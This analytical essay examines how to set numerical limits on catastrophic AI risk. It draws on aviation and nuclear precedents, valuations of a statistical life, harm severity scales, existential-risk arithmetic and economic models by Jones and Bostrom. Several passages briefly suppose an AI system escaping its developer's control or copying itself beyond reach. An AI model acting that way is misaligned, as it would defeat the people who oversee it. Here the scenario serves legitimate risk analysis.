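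On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight, and the aircraft crashed, killing 189 people. The same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight on 10 March 2019, killing 157. The pilots faced several alarms at once and did not respond as Boeing had assumed. A congressional investigation found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator and had described the result as catastrophic.

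The permitted rate for a "major" failure is 10,000 times higher than for a "catastrophic" one. Within these limits, a fleet of 400 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, could have a major failure about 12 times a year and a particular catastrophic failure about once in 800 years. With the correct classification, the rule against single faults would also have prohibited relying on one sensor.

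The software process could not catch the mistake, because MCAS did what its designers had specified. The mistake was an assumption about people, which counting sensor failures would not have revealed. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 fatal accidents over its lifetime. The FAA warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

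An AI company could make a similar mistake if it judged that a model offers little help with weapons because users would struggle with the laboratory work. If that assumption were wrong, the model could be unsafe even if the company had accurately measured how often its filters fail.

### What frontier AI has and lacks

Aviation regulators had a long accident record to start from. Nuclear regulators had seen few serious accidents, but they had failure records for many of the parts and understood how those parts worked together. There is little equivalent evidence for AI. Experts from the nuclear, aviation and AI industries discussed the comparison at the AI Action Summit in France. The OECD's *Insights from the AI Action Summit* reports their view that frontier systems are new, change constantly, have little incident data and can do so many things that their risks are hard to estimate. Some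 participants replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss limits for it.

The history supports that reply up to a point. The NRC's advisers proposed numerical goals only five years after the first full risk study, and acknowledged that the estimates would be very uncertain. But they could build an estimate from the failure rates of parts such as pumps and valves, and nobody has found parts of an AI model with known failure rates that add up to the behaviour of the whole. Wasil and colleagues argue that a poor understanding of a system is itself a source of risk. They quote the physicist Richard Feynman on the Challenger space shuttle, whose seals had been damaged on earlier flights without causing a disaster. Feynman argued that this earlier luck did not guarantee safety unless engineers understood the damage completely.

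Experience accumulates much faster with AI than with aircraft. If 100 million people each used a model for an hour a day, they would reach a billion hours in 10 days. A company could learn a lot about rare accidental failures from this use, though only after release. It would learn much less about deliberate misuse, because attackers, unlike ordinary users, search for the one request that works.

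Experience is also less useful when the design keeps changing. Airlines fly the same type of aircraft for decades, and engineers can apply what they learn from one crash to every other aircraft of that type. AI companies replace their models within months and change the safeguards in between, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5's biology filter. Evidence about one version may not hold for the next, particularly if the next has new capabilities.

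Reactors and airliners also need approval from a regulator that can refuse it. An American company needs no licence to release a frontier model, so if it misses its own target, it can change the target. But having a regulator isn't enough. The FAA had delegated much of the checking of the 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees. The NRC has lost some of its independence too. In a letter to state radiation officials, the NRC (2026) explained that its important rules must now go through White House review under an executive order.

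The hazards in both industries have limits that the hazards of AI may not have. An airliner carries a few hundred people, and the NRC's health limits cover people within 10 miles of a reactor. A severe reactor accident can do damage much further away, but physics still limits how much radioactive material can escape. An epidemic, or an AI system that escaped human control, could reach almost anyone.

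The nuclear and aviation precedents apply least well to frontier AI when harm is deliberate. The NRC left sabotage out of its goals, and aviation's one-in-a-billion figure covers failures of the aircraft's systems, not hijackings. Both industries handle attackers with guards, locked doors and background checks. The AI danger estimated most carefully so far is a deliberate epidemic, the kind of risk both regulators left out of their numbers.

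## Can deaths, money and other harms be measured on one scale?

Regulators of chemical plants, reactors and airliners mostly limit deaths, or the accidents likely to cause them. AI could kill people too, but it could also wipe out savings, shut down power grids, expose private records, distort elections or escape its operators' control. Anyone who wants a single limit on AI risk needs a way to compare these harms, as governments already do with deaths and money.

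### Putting a price on a small risk

The value of a statistical life is the sum a society will spend on small risk reductions that together prevent one expected death. Economists can estimate it from wages. Suppose 10,000 workers each take on an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of death a year, and each earns $1,420 a year more than people in similar but safer jobs. Together they accept $14.2 million in extra pay for one expected death. I chose these wages to match the US Department of Transportation's figure. Its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives $14.2 million for 2025. The figure for 2012 was $9.1 million, and the department has since adjusted it only for prices and real incomes.

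Like Starr's accident records, wages can mislead when workers have little choice. Taken at face value, the wages of the coal miners who earned less in more dangerous mines would imply that they put a negative value on their own safety. Researchers can also study what people pay for safer products. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) lists purchases alongside job choices as decisions in which safety matters.

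Britain uses surveys to put a monetary value on preventing a death. Asking people what they would pay to avoid a 1-in-100,000 risk tends to produce erratic answers, so researchers sometimes ask two questions instead: what someone would pay to avoid a certain injury, and what risk of death they would accept in a treatment that cured it. A person who would pay £2,000 and accept a 1-in-1,000 risk has implicitly valued preventing a death at £2 million. If they would actually accept only a 1-in-2,000 risk, the value doubles to £4 million. Chilton, Jones-Lee and colleagues (2020), in *A scoping study on the valuation of risks to life and health*, recommend this "chained" method for a new British survey, but acknowledge the concern that it magnifies vague preferences. They found that the official British value came from a very small survey in the 1990s.

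The British figure is £2.41 million for each person killed on the roads, at 2023 prices, according to Transport Scotland's *Cost per casualty by severity for GB (£) at 2022 prices*. At $1.30 to the pound, that is about $3.1 million, less than a quarter of the American figure. An AI company with users in both countries would have to choose one value for everyone or count an American death as worse than a British one.

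Officials also disagree about whether to count deaths or years of life. Counting years gives a child's death more weight than a pensioner's, which many people find reasonable and others find offensive. In 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission decided to value preventing a child's death at twice the adult figure. It withdrew the policy in February 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*. Estimates of the value of a year of life also vary widely, and Chilton and colleagues found a range from £216 to £230,113.

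HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's guide to judging policies, tells officials not to use its monetary value for preventing a death in rescues. Someone who wants $1,420 to face a 1-in-10,000 risk of death would not accept 10,000 times as much, $14.2 million, to be killed. Such a value therefore becomes less meaningful as the risk to each person grows, and multiplying it by eight billion would not give a sensible price for human extinction.

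### What Americans could pay for a year of life

*Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (1995), by Tammy Tengs and colleagues, compares American evidence on what 587 measures cost per year of life saved. Tengs and her colleagues took the estimates from published economic analyses and adjusted them, where they could, to make them comparable. Some measures saved more money than they cost, while others cost more than $10 billion per year of life. If a society had a single tolerance for risk, one might expect it to pay about the same to save a year of life whatever the danger.

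| Type of measure | Median cost per year of life saved |
|---|---|
| Medicine | $19,000 |
| Preventing injuries | $48,000 |
| Controlling toxins | $2,800,000 |
| All measures | $42,000 |

For $28 million, the median toxin control would save 10 years of life and the median medical measure nearly 1,500. A regulator who wanted to apply society's existing risk tolerance to AI would have to choose which of these to follow. A safeguard that cost $500,000 per year of life saved would be expensive compared with the median medical measure but cheap compared with the median toxin control.

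The usual reply is that people reasonably treat different kinds of risk differently. Unlike most medical treatments, drinking polluted water is rarely a choice, and the polluter keeps the profit. Slovic's research found that people want stricter control of risks imposed on them in this way. This is a fair reason to spend more on controlling toxins, but it doesn't explain a factor of 147, which nobody seems to have chosen openly.

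Tengs and colleagues counted any strategy that reduces the chance of early death as a measure, so their list could include measures that nobody had adopted. If regulators rejected the most expensive toxin controls, actual spending was less uneven than the median costs suggest. Even so, I would not trust a claim that an AI limit reflects "society's risk tolerance" unless whoever made it named the dangers it was based on. An AI regulator that wants to treat an imposed catastrophe as worse than an ordinary accident would do better to choose a multiplier and defend it.

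### One attack, four answers

Suppose someone uses an AI model to attack a hospital network. Thirty patients die, the damage comes to $600 million, and the attacker publishes the medical records of five million people. This table shows four ways of judging the attack. The money and equivalent-death methods use the American value of $14.2 million per death, and the severity bands come from the expert survey discussed below.

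| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Money | $426 million for the deaths plus $600 million in damage, or about $1.03 billion |
| Equivalent deaths | 30 deaths plus damage worth 42 more, or 72 |
| Severity bands, from 1 to 5 | 3 for the deaths, 4 for the financial loss, 4 for the lost privacy |
| Separate limits of 50 deaths and $1 billion | below both limits |

If harms are measured in money, a company can compare the total with the cost of a safeguard, as ALARP requires. Financial losses may also become easier to estimate. The US government already makes insurers price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. But the same loss hurts a poor family more than a rich one. HM Treasury lets analysts correct for this by multiplying the loss by a weight, which is the national median income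 divided by the affected group's median income, raised to the power of 1.3. For a group with half the national median income, a loss of £1,000 then counts as about £2,460.

Financial losses can also be converted into equivalent deaths at the same exchange rate. This lets a regulator put the attack on an F-N curve, but it counts a large financial loss as though 42 people had died. Both methods also leave out the stolen records unless someone puts a price on privacy.

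Bands can include privacy without giving it a monetary value, though they discard a lot of information. Separate limits avoid adding unlike harms together, but an event can do serious damage in several ways and stay just below each limit. The attack above would stay within the limits, while one that killed 51 people and damaged nothing would exceed one.

Loss of control doesn't fit well into any of the four. An AI system that had copied itself beyond its developer's reach but hadn't yet harmed anyone would score close to zero, even though nobody could reliably stop it. A regulator could include the deaths it might later cause, but would have to guess how many. It may be better to treat the escape itself as something to limit.

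### A scale with ten columns

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 study, surveyed 272 experts to compare AI harms. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see one another's reasons in between. For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. The researchers defined every level for ten kinds of harm, four of which appear here.

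| Level | Deaths | Financial loss | Democracy | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, minor | none, but injuries | $10,000 to $1 million | election interference | up to 1,000 people identified |
| 3, substantial | 1 to 99 | $1 million to $100 million | systematic voter suppression | up to 1 million people identified |
| 4, severe | up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion | authoritarian takeover | more than 1 million people affected |
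| 5, catastrophic | more than 1 million | $100 billion or more | global democratic collapse | total surveillance state |

Harms in the same row are supposed to be about equally bad, which gives some odd results. Election interference is rated about as bad as losing $10,000, and an authoritarian takeover about as bad as losing $100 million. A cyberattack that cost $100 billion would be rated catastrophic, but an epidemic that killed 900,000 people would be rated only severe, even though those deaths would amount to nearly $13 trillion at the value of a statistical life used in the US.

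The researchers tested the scale on six experts and adjusted it. They raised the bottom of the catastrophic level from $10 billion to $100 billion because some existing harms already cost more than $10 billion. This left a loss of $50 billion without a level. They acknowledge that harms at the same level in different columns may not be equally severe, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might belong at the same level as more than 100 million deaths.

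The mismatch makes the results hard to compare. Even with sensible safeguards, the experts gave environmental harm a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, and they gave AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks the same chance. One expert may have pictured a million deaths and another a loss of $100 billion, which is less than a thousandth of the world's yearly output.

Risks with similar average severity scores can have different chances of catastrophe. Dangerous AI capabilities scored 3.49 out of 5 and false information 3.44, but the experts gave them a 21.5% and a 12.8% chance of catastrophe. In a more extreme, invented case, one risk is certain to cause level-3 harm and another is equally likely to cause level 1 or level 5, so both average 3. The first kills at most 99 people, while the second could kill at least half a million on average. A regulator could use such a scale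 to decide what to examine first, but I don't think it could justify a limit on risk.

### The price per death

Any definition that sets thresholds for both deaths and financial damage implies a price per death, even if its drafters didn't intend one. For example, California's law on frontier AI uses thresholds of 50 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion in property damage. If those thresholds are equally serious, each death or serious injury is equivalent to $20 million in property damage.

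OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. If these two thresholds are treated as equally severe, 2,000 casualties and $200 billion imply a value of $100 million per casualty. Because the framework gives no exact figures, the implied value could range from about $22 million (9,000 casualties and $200 billion) to $450 million (2,000 casualties and $900 billion).

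National risk assessments also put deaths and money on one scale. The Strategist's *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025) describes an exercise in which 64 experts applied the British government's method to AI threats in Australia. They considered it 40–50% likely that AI would give people access to dangerous capabilities, such as building bioweapons, and cause at least moderate harm within five years. They expected this harm to amount to 201 to 1,000 deaths or $2 billion to $20 billion in damage a year. Using the same scale for every threat let them compare loss of control over AI with a pandemic.

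| Definition | Deaths or casualties | Money | Implied price each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi study, bottom of "severe" | 100 | $100 million | $1 million |
| Delphi study, bottom of "catastrophic" | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |
| Australian exercise, "moderate" | more than 9 | more than $20 million | about $2 million |
| Australian exercise, the bioweapons band | 201 to 1,000 | $2 billion to $20 billion | $10 million to $20 million |
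| California's law | 50 | $1 billion | $20 million |
| OpenAI's framework | thousands | hundreds of billions | about $100 million |

The Australian figures are presumably in Australian dollars, which are worth less than American ones, but that hardly matters when the prices differ by a factor of 1,000. The price per death falls as disasters get larger in the Delphi study and rises in the Australian exercise. The fall is hard to justify on principle, since it makes the millionth death count for less than the hundredth.

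A company that wants to stay below both limits has a reason to work as hard to prevent $1 billion in damage as to prevent 50 deaths, even though the drafters probably meant the two numbers only to mark events serious enough to need attention, not to trade one for the other. Drafters should at least divide the dollar threshold by the death threshold before they publish. If the result is far from the official value of a statistical life, they can change a threshold or explain the difference. OpenAI may have chosen its high dollar figure per death deliberately, for example, so that financial losses must be enormous before they count as much as deaths.

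### Rights and political freedom

The same division is much less helpful for rights. Suppose an AI surveillance system would add $50 billion to a country's economy and let its government find and jail opposition voters. If an analyst prices the lost freedom at $40 billion, the system passes. But the prisoners get none of the money, and most people would say that their rights should not be traded for money at all.

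What people would pay to keep their rights is a poor measure of what those rights are worth, because rich people can offer more for a vote than poor people can, and votes are meant to count equally. Political freedom also lets people correct other mistakes. Voters can replace a government they think has undervalued safety, but under permanent authoritarian rule they couldn't revise any valuation, including the one that led to the loss of their freedom.

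A scale that counts only deaths and dollars in effect gives rights and elections a value of zero. HM Treasury warns that declining to value safety would have the same effect. When the Delphi study asked experts for their three greatest concerns, the five most common answers included the centralisation of power, disinformation and the loss of a shared reality. A model could make all of these worse without killing anyone or causing a measurable financial loss.

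The Delphi scale had no column for harm to animals or to AI systems, if AI systems can be harmed. For AI systems, the researchers told experts to adapt the human rights column. Many found this difficult, and the researchers warned readers not to take the resulting low scores as evidence that the issue was unimportant.

HM Treasury's solution is to list effects that nobody can price next to the financial total and work out how much they would have to be worth to change the decision. If a safeguard that helps protect elections costs $50 million a year and prevents $30 million worth of deaths and damage a year, officials need only ask whether that protection is worth at least $20 million a year. They can often answer that without knowing its exact value. I would instead set a separate limit on the risk of permanent authoritarian rule, because a large enough profit could outweigh any price an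 analyst chose for it.

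## What changes when everyone could die?

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape its future. Most ways of limiting risk rely on people responding after a disaster, which nobody could do after extinction. For example, a court can make a company compensate the families of people it kills, and regulators can rewrite their rules after an accident, as American officials did after Three Mile Island.

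Human extinction also has no useful accident record. Aviation regulators started from the number of past crashes, but people will always find no human extinction in their past, even if their ancestors survived only by luck. Starr's idea that societies find an acceptable level of risk by trial and error fails too, because no one would survive the first error to learn from it.

A death count can also miss an existential catastrophe. If an AI system took permanent control of the world and kept everyone alive and comfortable, an F-N curve would show no deaths. If everyone died, the count would be about eight billion, which leaves out the people who might have lived later. Philosophers disagree about whether those people should be counted.

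### How yearly risks accumulate

An existential catastrophe can happen only once, so the important figure is the chance of getting through a whole period without one. If the yearly risk is *p*, the chance of surviving *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 0.1% a year, humanity's chance of surviving a century is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90.5%, which leaves a risk of about 9.5%.

| Yearly risk | Over 10 years | Over 100 years | Over 1,000 years |
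|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | more than 99.99% |

A yearly limit that sounds strict can therefore allow a large total risk. Ten companies that each ran a 0.1% yearly risk would together create a yearly risk of about 1%, as in the bottom row. But the table assumes the risk stays constant. If it started at 1% and halved every year, the total would never exceed 2%. This is why people who expect AI to be dangerous only for a short period can accept a yearly risk that would almost certainly kill everyone eventually if it were permanent.

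### The collider debate

Physicists were the first to argue about how much existential risk an experiment should be allowed to carry. Before the first atomic bomb test, scientists at Los Alamos checked whether the explosion could set fire to the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, reportedly said later that he would have stopped the test if the chance of global catastrophe had been above three in a million. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) found no basis for that figure in the scientists' report, which gave strong physical arguments against the danger but no probability. The physicist Hans Bethe thought Compton had made the number up.

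The question returned in 1999, when Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was about to open the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC). The physicist Frank Wilczek had mentioned in a magazine that the collider might produce strangelets, hypothetical lumps of an unusual kind of matter. If strangelets were stable and negatively charged, one might absorb ordinary atoms until it had consumed the Earth. Wilczek considered such a disaster implausible, but newspapers reported the possibility. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), Brookhaven's director then asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the danger.

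*Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* concluded that well-established physical laws firmly excluded a catastrophe. It also offered evidence that relied less on theory. Cosmic rays have struck the Moon for 4.5 billion years, in collisions similar to those at RHIC. If such collisions readily produced dangerous strangelets, the Moon would no longer exist.

This argument sets an upper bound on the risk but doesn't show that it is zero. Under some assumptions about strangelets, the four physicists' first calculations allowed a chance of catastrophe as high as 1 in 10,000 over the collider's ten-year life. They described this as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". A second group used the rate at which stars explode to put the chance below 1 in 50 million.

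Kent multiplied these limits by the world's population, then about six billion. A 1-in-50-million chance of killing everyone means 120 expected deaths. The Brookhaven group later tightened its weakest limit to 1 in 100,000, which still allowed 60,000 expected deaths. With today's eight billion people, a risk of 1 in 100 million each year means 80 expected deaths a year. Kent argued that no government would have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 bystanders, and that a gamble with the same expected deaths was at least as bad. Alvaro de Rújula, who led a panel at the European laboratory CERN, called the multiplication "absurd".

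Kent's arithmetic was right, but the figure of 120 was based on the largest risk that the evidence could not rule out. If the physicists' theory was correct, the true risk was zero. Kent accepted this and sensibly proposed that a limit is reassuring by itself only if people would still go ahead if they knew the risk was exactly that high.

The second group had also said that its limit made the collider safe to run for 500 million years. That is 50 million decades, each with a risk of up to 1 in 50 million, so the limit allowed up to a 63% chance of destroying the Earth over that time.

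After Kent's criticisms, the Brookhaven physicists withdrew their reassurances and declined to decide what limit on the risk would be acceptable. Kent (2000) notes in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* that they also admitted that strangelets with certain unlucky properties could invalidate all the limits based on evidence from space. By Kent's account, officials had approved the collider partly because of the original review, and Brookhaven did not seek approval again. The collider ran without destroying the Earth, but that outcome would have been very likely even if the risk had been 1 in 10,000.

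Kent derived a limit from British radiation rules, which at the time did not accept more than about a one-in-a-million yearly risk of an event that would kill around five people. The world's population is about a billion times larger than that group, so Kent reasoned that the yearly risk of killing everyone should be far below 1 in 10¹⁵. Like the Dutch limit for a million deaths, this is too strict for any safety analysis to confirm. Kent conceded that the collider's possible benefits might justify a looser limit. Kent's more practical proposal was to agree on a limit before an experiment is ready, and to involve experts who have no stake in it.

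The risks debated in AI are much larger. Physicists argued over whether 1 in 50 million was low enough, whereas in a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Even 5% is 2.5 million times the collider limit. AI developers also have no established theory that rules out a catastrophe. But AI could bring benefits that no collider could.

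### Counting only people now alive

Any limit on extinction risk depends on what would be lost. On one view, an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody, and people who are never born lose nothing. Extinction is then bad because of what it does to the people alive at the time. This view still supports strict limits, since a 1% chance of killing eight billion people means 80 million expected deaths.

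The philosopher Derek Parfit challenged this view in 1984 by comparing peace with two nuclear wars, one that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than that between peace and the smaller war, because the survivors of the smaller war could rebuild civilisation. If only people now alive count, the larger war is barely 1% worse. Kent suggested asking the public a similar question, but thought people had not debated it enough for anyone to know the majority view.

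Another objection is that a strict version of the view would let a company bury waste that will poison people in 300 years. The British radiation rules rejected this by giving future people at least as much protection as those now living, and Kent cites the rules as support for counting future lives. But the rules only protect people who will exist, and don't imply a duty to ensure that future people exist, which is the point in dispute.

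### Counting people who could live later

Parfit's conclusion instead assumes that a life matters equally whenever someone lives it, and that the absence of good future lives is a loss. Toby Ord, another philosopher, adds in *The Precipice* (2020) that humanity's future could be vast. Kent's rough estimate assumes ten billion people at a time, living 100 years each, for the billion years that the Earth may remain habitable. That gives 10¹⁷ lives, which would make extinction about ten million times worse than the deaths of everyone then alive would be by themselves.

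With so much at stake, tiny changes in risk outweigh almost everything else. By Kent's estimate, cutting extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth a billion lives. Kent's limit on the collider's risk would fall to 1 in 10²² a year.

Kent admitted that it is hard to say who bears the loss if future people never exist. His estimate of 10¹⁷ future lives also depends on people reducing the yearly risk of extinction almost to zero and keeping it there. If the risk stayed at 0.1% a year, humanity would last another 1,000 years on average, and the expected number of future lives would be about 10¹¹. That is a million times fewer, but still more than ten for each person now alive.

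Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that a democratic government can't base its policy on giving future people this much weight, which would require it to reduce existential risk even if the present generation had to make extreme sacrifices. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes. This seems the better argument to put to a regulator, because it doesn't require voters to agree about people who may never exist.

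### Refusing to trade extinction for anything

A third view holds that no benefit can compensate for the end of humanity, and that nobody is entitled to risk it on everyone else's behalf. On this view, no avoidable risk of extinction is acceptable. Hong Kong applies a similar rule to industrial accidents, with a cut-off at 1,000 deaths.

A rule against any risk of extinction is hard to apply because every option carries some risk. Without advanced AI, people would still face nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which AI might help prevent. The rule would then require the option with the lowest total risk of extinction, which could mean building AI. It would also forbid a cure for cancer that added a 1-in-10¹⁵ chance of extinction. Supporters could avoid this by ignoring risks below some tiny level, but they would still have to choose that level.

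Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a worldwide ban on advanced AI, and their case for it doesn't depend on this rule. They believe that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would almost certainly kill everyone. If they are right, all three views forbid building it.

### Jones's model of growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023, published in a journal in 2024), the economist Charles Jones tries to calculate how much extinction risk a society should accept in exchange for wealth. His model assumes an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. A planner decides how many years to run it, counting either only the existing population or a population that grows at a fixed rate. Jones stresses that the risk figure is made up.

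In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. A 1% risk of death is therefore as bad as losing about 6% of a year's consumption. This is less than the 10% gain, so the planner starts the AI. As people get richer, each extra dollar matters less to them compared with staying alive. The planner stops once a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, because the 1% risk then cancels out the 10% gain.

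The stopping point depends on how quickly extra money loses its value, which economists call the curvature of utility and measure with a number, γ.

| γ | Years of running the AI | Final consumption, compared with today | Accepted risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, but when γ is 2, well-being has a ceiling. On Jones's figures, an average American is at six-sevenths of that ceiling, so even infinite wealth could add only the last seventh. A planner who compared infinite wealth with today's living standards would accept at most a 1-in-7 risk, or 14%. Ordinary growth would deliver much of the improvement anyway, and accounting for it lowers the accepted risk to 7%.

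The results are just as sensitive to the yearly risk. If it is 2% instead of 1%, the first year costs 12% of consumption and gains only 10%, so the planner does not start the AI for any value of γ in the table.

Longer lives raise the accepted risk more than greater wealth does, because extra years of life don't lose their value in the model as extra money does. In a second version of the model, the planner faces a single risk at the start. If AI halves the death rate as well as bringing 10% growth, the risk the planner accepts rises from 4.9% to 29% when γ is 2, and from 1.9% to 26.5% when γ is 3.

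Giving future years more weight can raise or lower the risk the planner accepts. If AI brings only wealth, the accepted risk falls towards zero as that weight increases. If AI also halves the death rate, the accepted risk of extinction can exceed 90%, which few people who worry about future generations would tolerate. It can get that high because the model keeps the birth rate constant, so longer lives make the population grow faster forever, and the planner treats a larger population as better.

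The model leaves out waiting until AI is safer. Houlden (2024) extended it in *The AI Dilemma* to include pauses for safety work. A 2025 correction to the code showed that pausing was best in some cases the original calculation had missed. The model's answer also depends on whose attitude to risk it uses. Jones told SIEPR, in *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* (2024), that the entrepreneurs designing AI may be more willing to gamble than the average person. Half the Australians in the SARA survey refused even a 1% risk of catastrophe.

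### How much to spend on reducing the risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that AI is coming and asks how much a society should pay to make it safer. Jones values preventing a death at $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than annual US GDP per capita.

In Jones's main example, the risk of extinction is 1% over ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's output would remove half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of national output every year for ten years. Jones also ran ten million simulations with different assumptions. The best share averaged 8.1%, or more than $2 trillion a year in the United States. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the simulations and zero in one-third, mostly because the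 risk was very small or money did little to reduce it.

These results count only people now alive. If Jones adds one future generation of the same size, optimal spending in the main example rises to 29.5% of output. The weakest assumption is how much spending reduces the risk, since nobody has measured it. Spending the optimal amount also doesn't make the remaining risk acceptable. In the main example, a 0.67% risk of extinction remains, or more than 50 million expected deaths worldwide.

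### Bostrom's case for launching soon

Nick Bostrom's earlier work gave enormous weight to future generations, but his *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) considers only people now alive. It compares ageing and all other causes of death to a disease that is fatal if untreated, and building superintelligence to risky surgery for it.

In the simplest model, the average person has 40 years left to live. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching it increases life expectancy if the chance of survival multiplied by 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk of extinction below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the risk would have to be below one in three.

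Bostrom then allows for waiting while safety research reduces the risk. The appendix to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* covers a case in which life after superintelligence is twice as good, people are mildly averse to gambling with their lifespans, and they care somewhat less about the distant future. If safety work cuts the risk of extinction by 10% a year, the best delay is about 13 months for a starting risk of 20%, which falls to about 18% by launch, and 8.4 years for a starting risk of 50%, which falls to about 21%. Bostrom advises developing the technology quickly and pausing briefly before using it fully, though he says the models don't support any particular policy by themselves.

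Bostrom overstates the harm of short delays by assuming that 2.5% of people die every year. That gives people 40 more years on average, but it would mean 200 million deaths a year. The real figure is about 62 million, based on the paper's own estimate of 170,000 deaths a day. In the basic timing model, if safety improves by 10% a year, launching immediately is best when the risk is below about 19%. With the real death rate, that cutoff falls to about 6%.

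The model also treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 97% of people. Jones makes the same assumption and acknowledges that many people would disagree with it. The model handles disempowerment even less well. Bostrom notes that misaligned AI, which has goals its makers did not intend, might not kill everyone, so the tolerable chance of building it could be as high as 100%. That conclusion follows from counting only the length and quality of existing lives, and it is a good reason not to use such a measure alone.

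Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom leaves out future people, the consent of those at risk, and most of what people want. Someone who hopes humanity will continue would lose more in an extinction than their own remaining years. In the forum discussion of Bostrom's paper, another critic argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom replied that he does not endorse the view as a complete ethical theory, but thinks it may be one part of a better one.

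Suppose superintelligence would prevent all 62 million yearly deaths as soon as it arrived. A one-year delay would then result in 62 million preventable deaths, and would have to reduce the risk of extinction by enough to make up for them. How large that reduction must be depends heavily on the ethical view.

| View | Cut in extinction risk needed to justify a one-year delay |
|---|---|
| Only people now alive count | about 0.8 percentage points |
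| 10¹⁷ future lives count too | less than 1 in a billion |
| Extinction is never worth risking | any cut at all |

If a year of safety work would reduce the risk from 5% to 4%, waiting is better even under the first view. But Bostrom warns that a delay could also increase the risk by moving the work to less careful developers or secret military programmes. Waiting would then be worse under all three views.

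## Should limits be set on risk or on what a model can do?

To check a model against a limit on catastrophic risk, a company has to estimate what strangers will do with it and how well everyone else will defend themselves. Counting the calculations in a training run or testing what the finished model can do is much easier. Most limits on AI therefore apply to training compute or capabilities, in the hope of also limiting risk.

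### Compute, capability and risk

Koessler and colleagues compare three kinds of limit.

| | Compute threshold | Capability threshold | Risk threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it limits | calculations during training | what the model can do | the probability and severity of harm |
| Example | 10²⁵ operations, in the EU's AI Act | helping a novice make a known biological weapon | a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of a certain disaster |
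| When a developer can check it | before training starts | once there is a model to test | after estimating who would misuse the model and what would stop them |
| What it can trigger | reports, closer testing, better security | specific safeguards or a pause | ideally, the decision to go ahead or stop |

Compute is the easiest to measure but the poorest guide to harm. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that it once suited regulators because developers improved their models mainly by scaling up pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. This took scarce chips and electricity, which governments could track, and the size of a training run roughly predicted how capable the model would be. Size is a weaker predictor when improvements come from reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for solving problems. Koessler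 and colleagues would use compute only to pick out models that need a closer look.

A capability is closer to the harm, but it is still only a hazard. A risk threshold also reflects who might misuse the model and how well society has prepared, and it lets a regulator apply the same limit to different dangers. A company that sets separate capability thresholds for biology and hacking could unknowingly accept ten times as much risk from one as from the other. A company that sets its risk limit in advance will also find it harder to call an estimate acceptable after seeing it.

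The main drawback of setting limits on risk is that risk estimates for AI are still very unreliable. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies choose a risk threshold, use it to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model. American nuclear regulators use their safety goals in a similar way.

### From a risk limit to a capability threshold

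To see how the derivation could work, suppose a regulator decides that no model may add more than 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a cyberattack that blacks out a large city for a week.

The company first lists the steps that lead from the model to the blackout. Attackers have to break into a power company's office network, get from there into the grid's control system, and do lasting damage before engineers stop them. Twenty groups try each year. Without AI, their chances at the three steps are 10%, 5% and 2%, so each attempt has a 1-in-10,000 chance of success. The yearly risk of a blackout from all 20 attempts is about 0.2%.

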